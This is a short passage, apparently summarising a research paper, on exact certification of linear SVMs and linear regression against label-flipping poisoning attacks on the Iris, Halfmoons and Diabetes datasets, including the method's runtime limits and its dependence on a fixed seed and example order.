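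They tested linear SVMs and linear regression on three small datasets:

- Iris, with 80 training examples of two kinds of flower and 4 features
- Halfmoons, with 100 synthetic examples and 9 features
- Diabetes, with 320 patients and 10 features

On Halfmoons, the solver proved the exact worst case within an hour only for attacks that flipped fewer than six labels. For larger attacks it still gave a valid limit on the damage. Earlier methods that propagate bounds step by step certified 0% accuracy in all these experiments, partly because each example has so much influence in such small datasets. Exact certification is possible for a linear model, but so far only on datasets small enough to check by hand. The guarantee also assumes a particular starting point and a fixed order of the examples, so retraining with a different random seed requires a new certificate.
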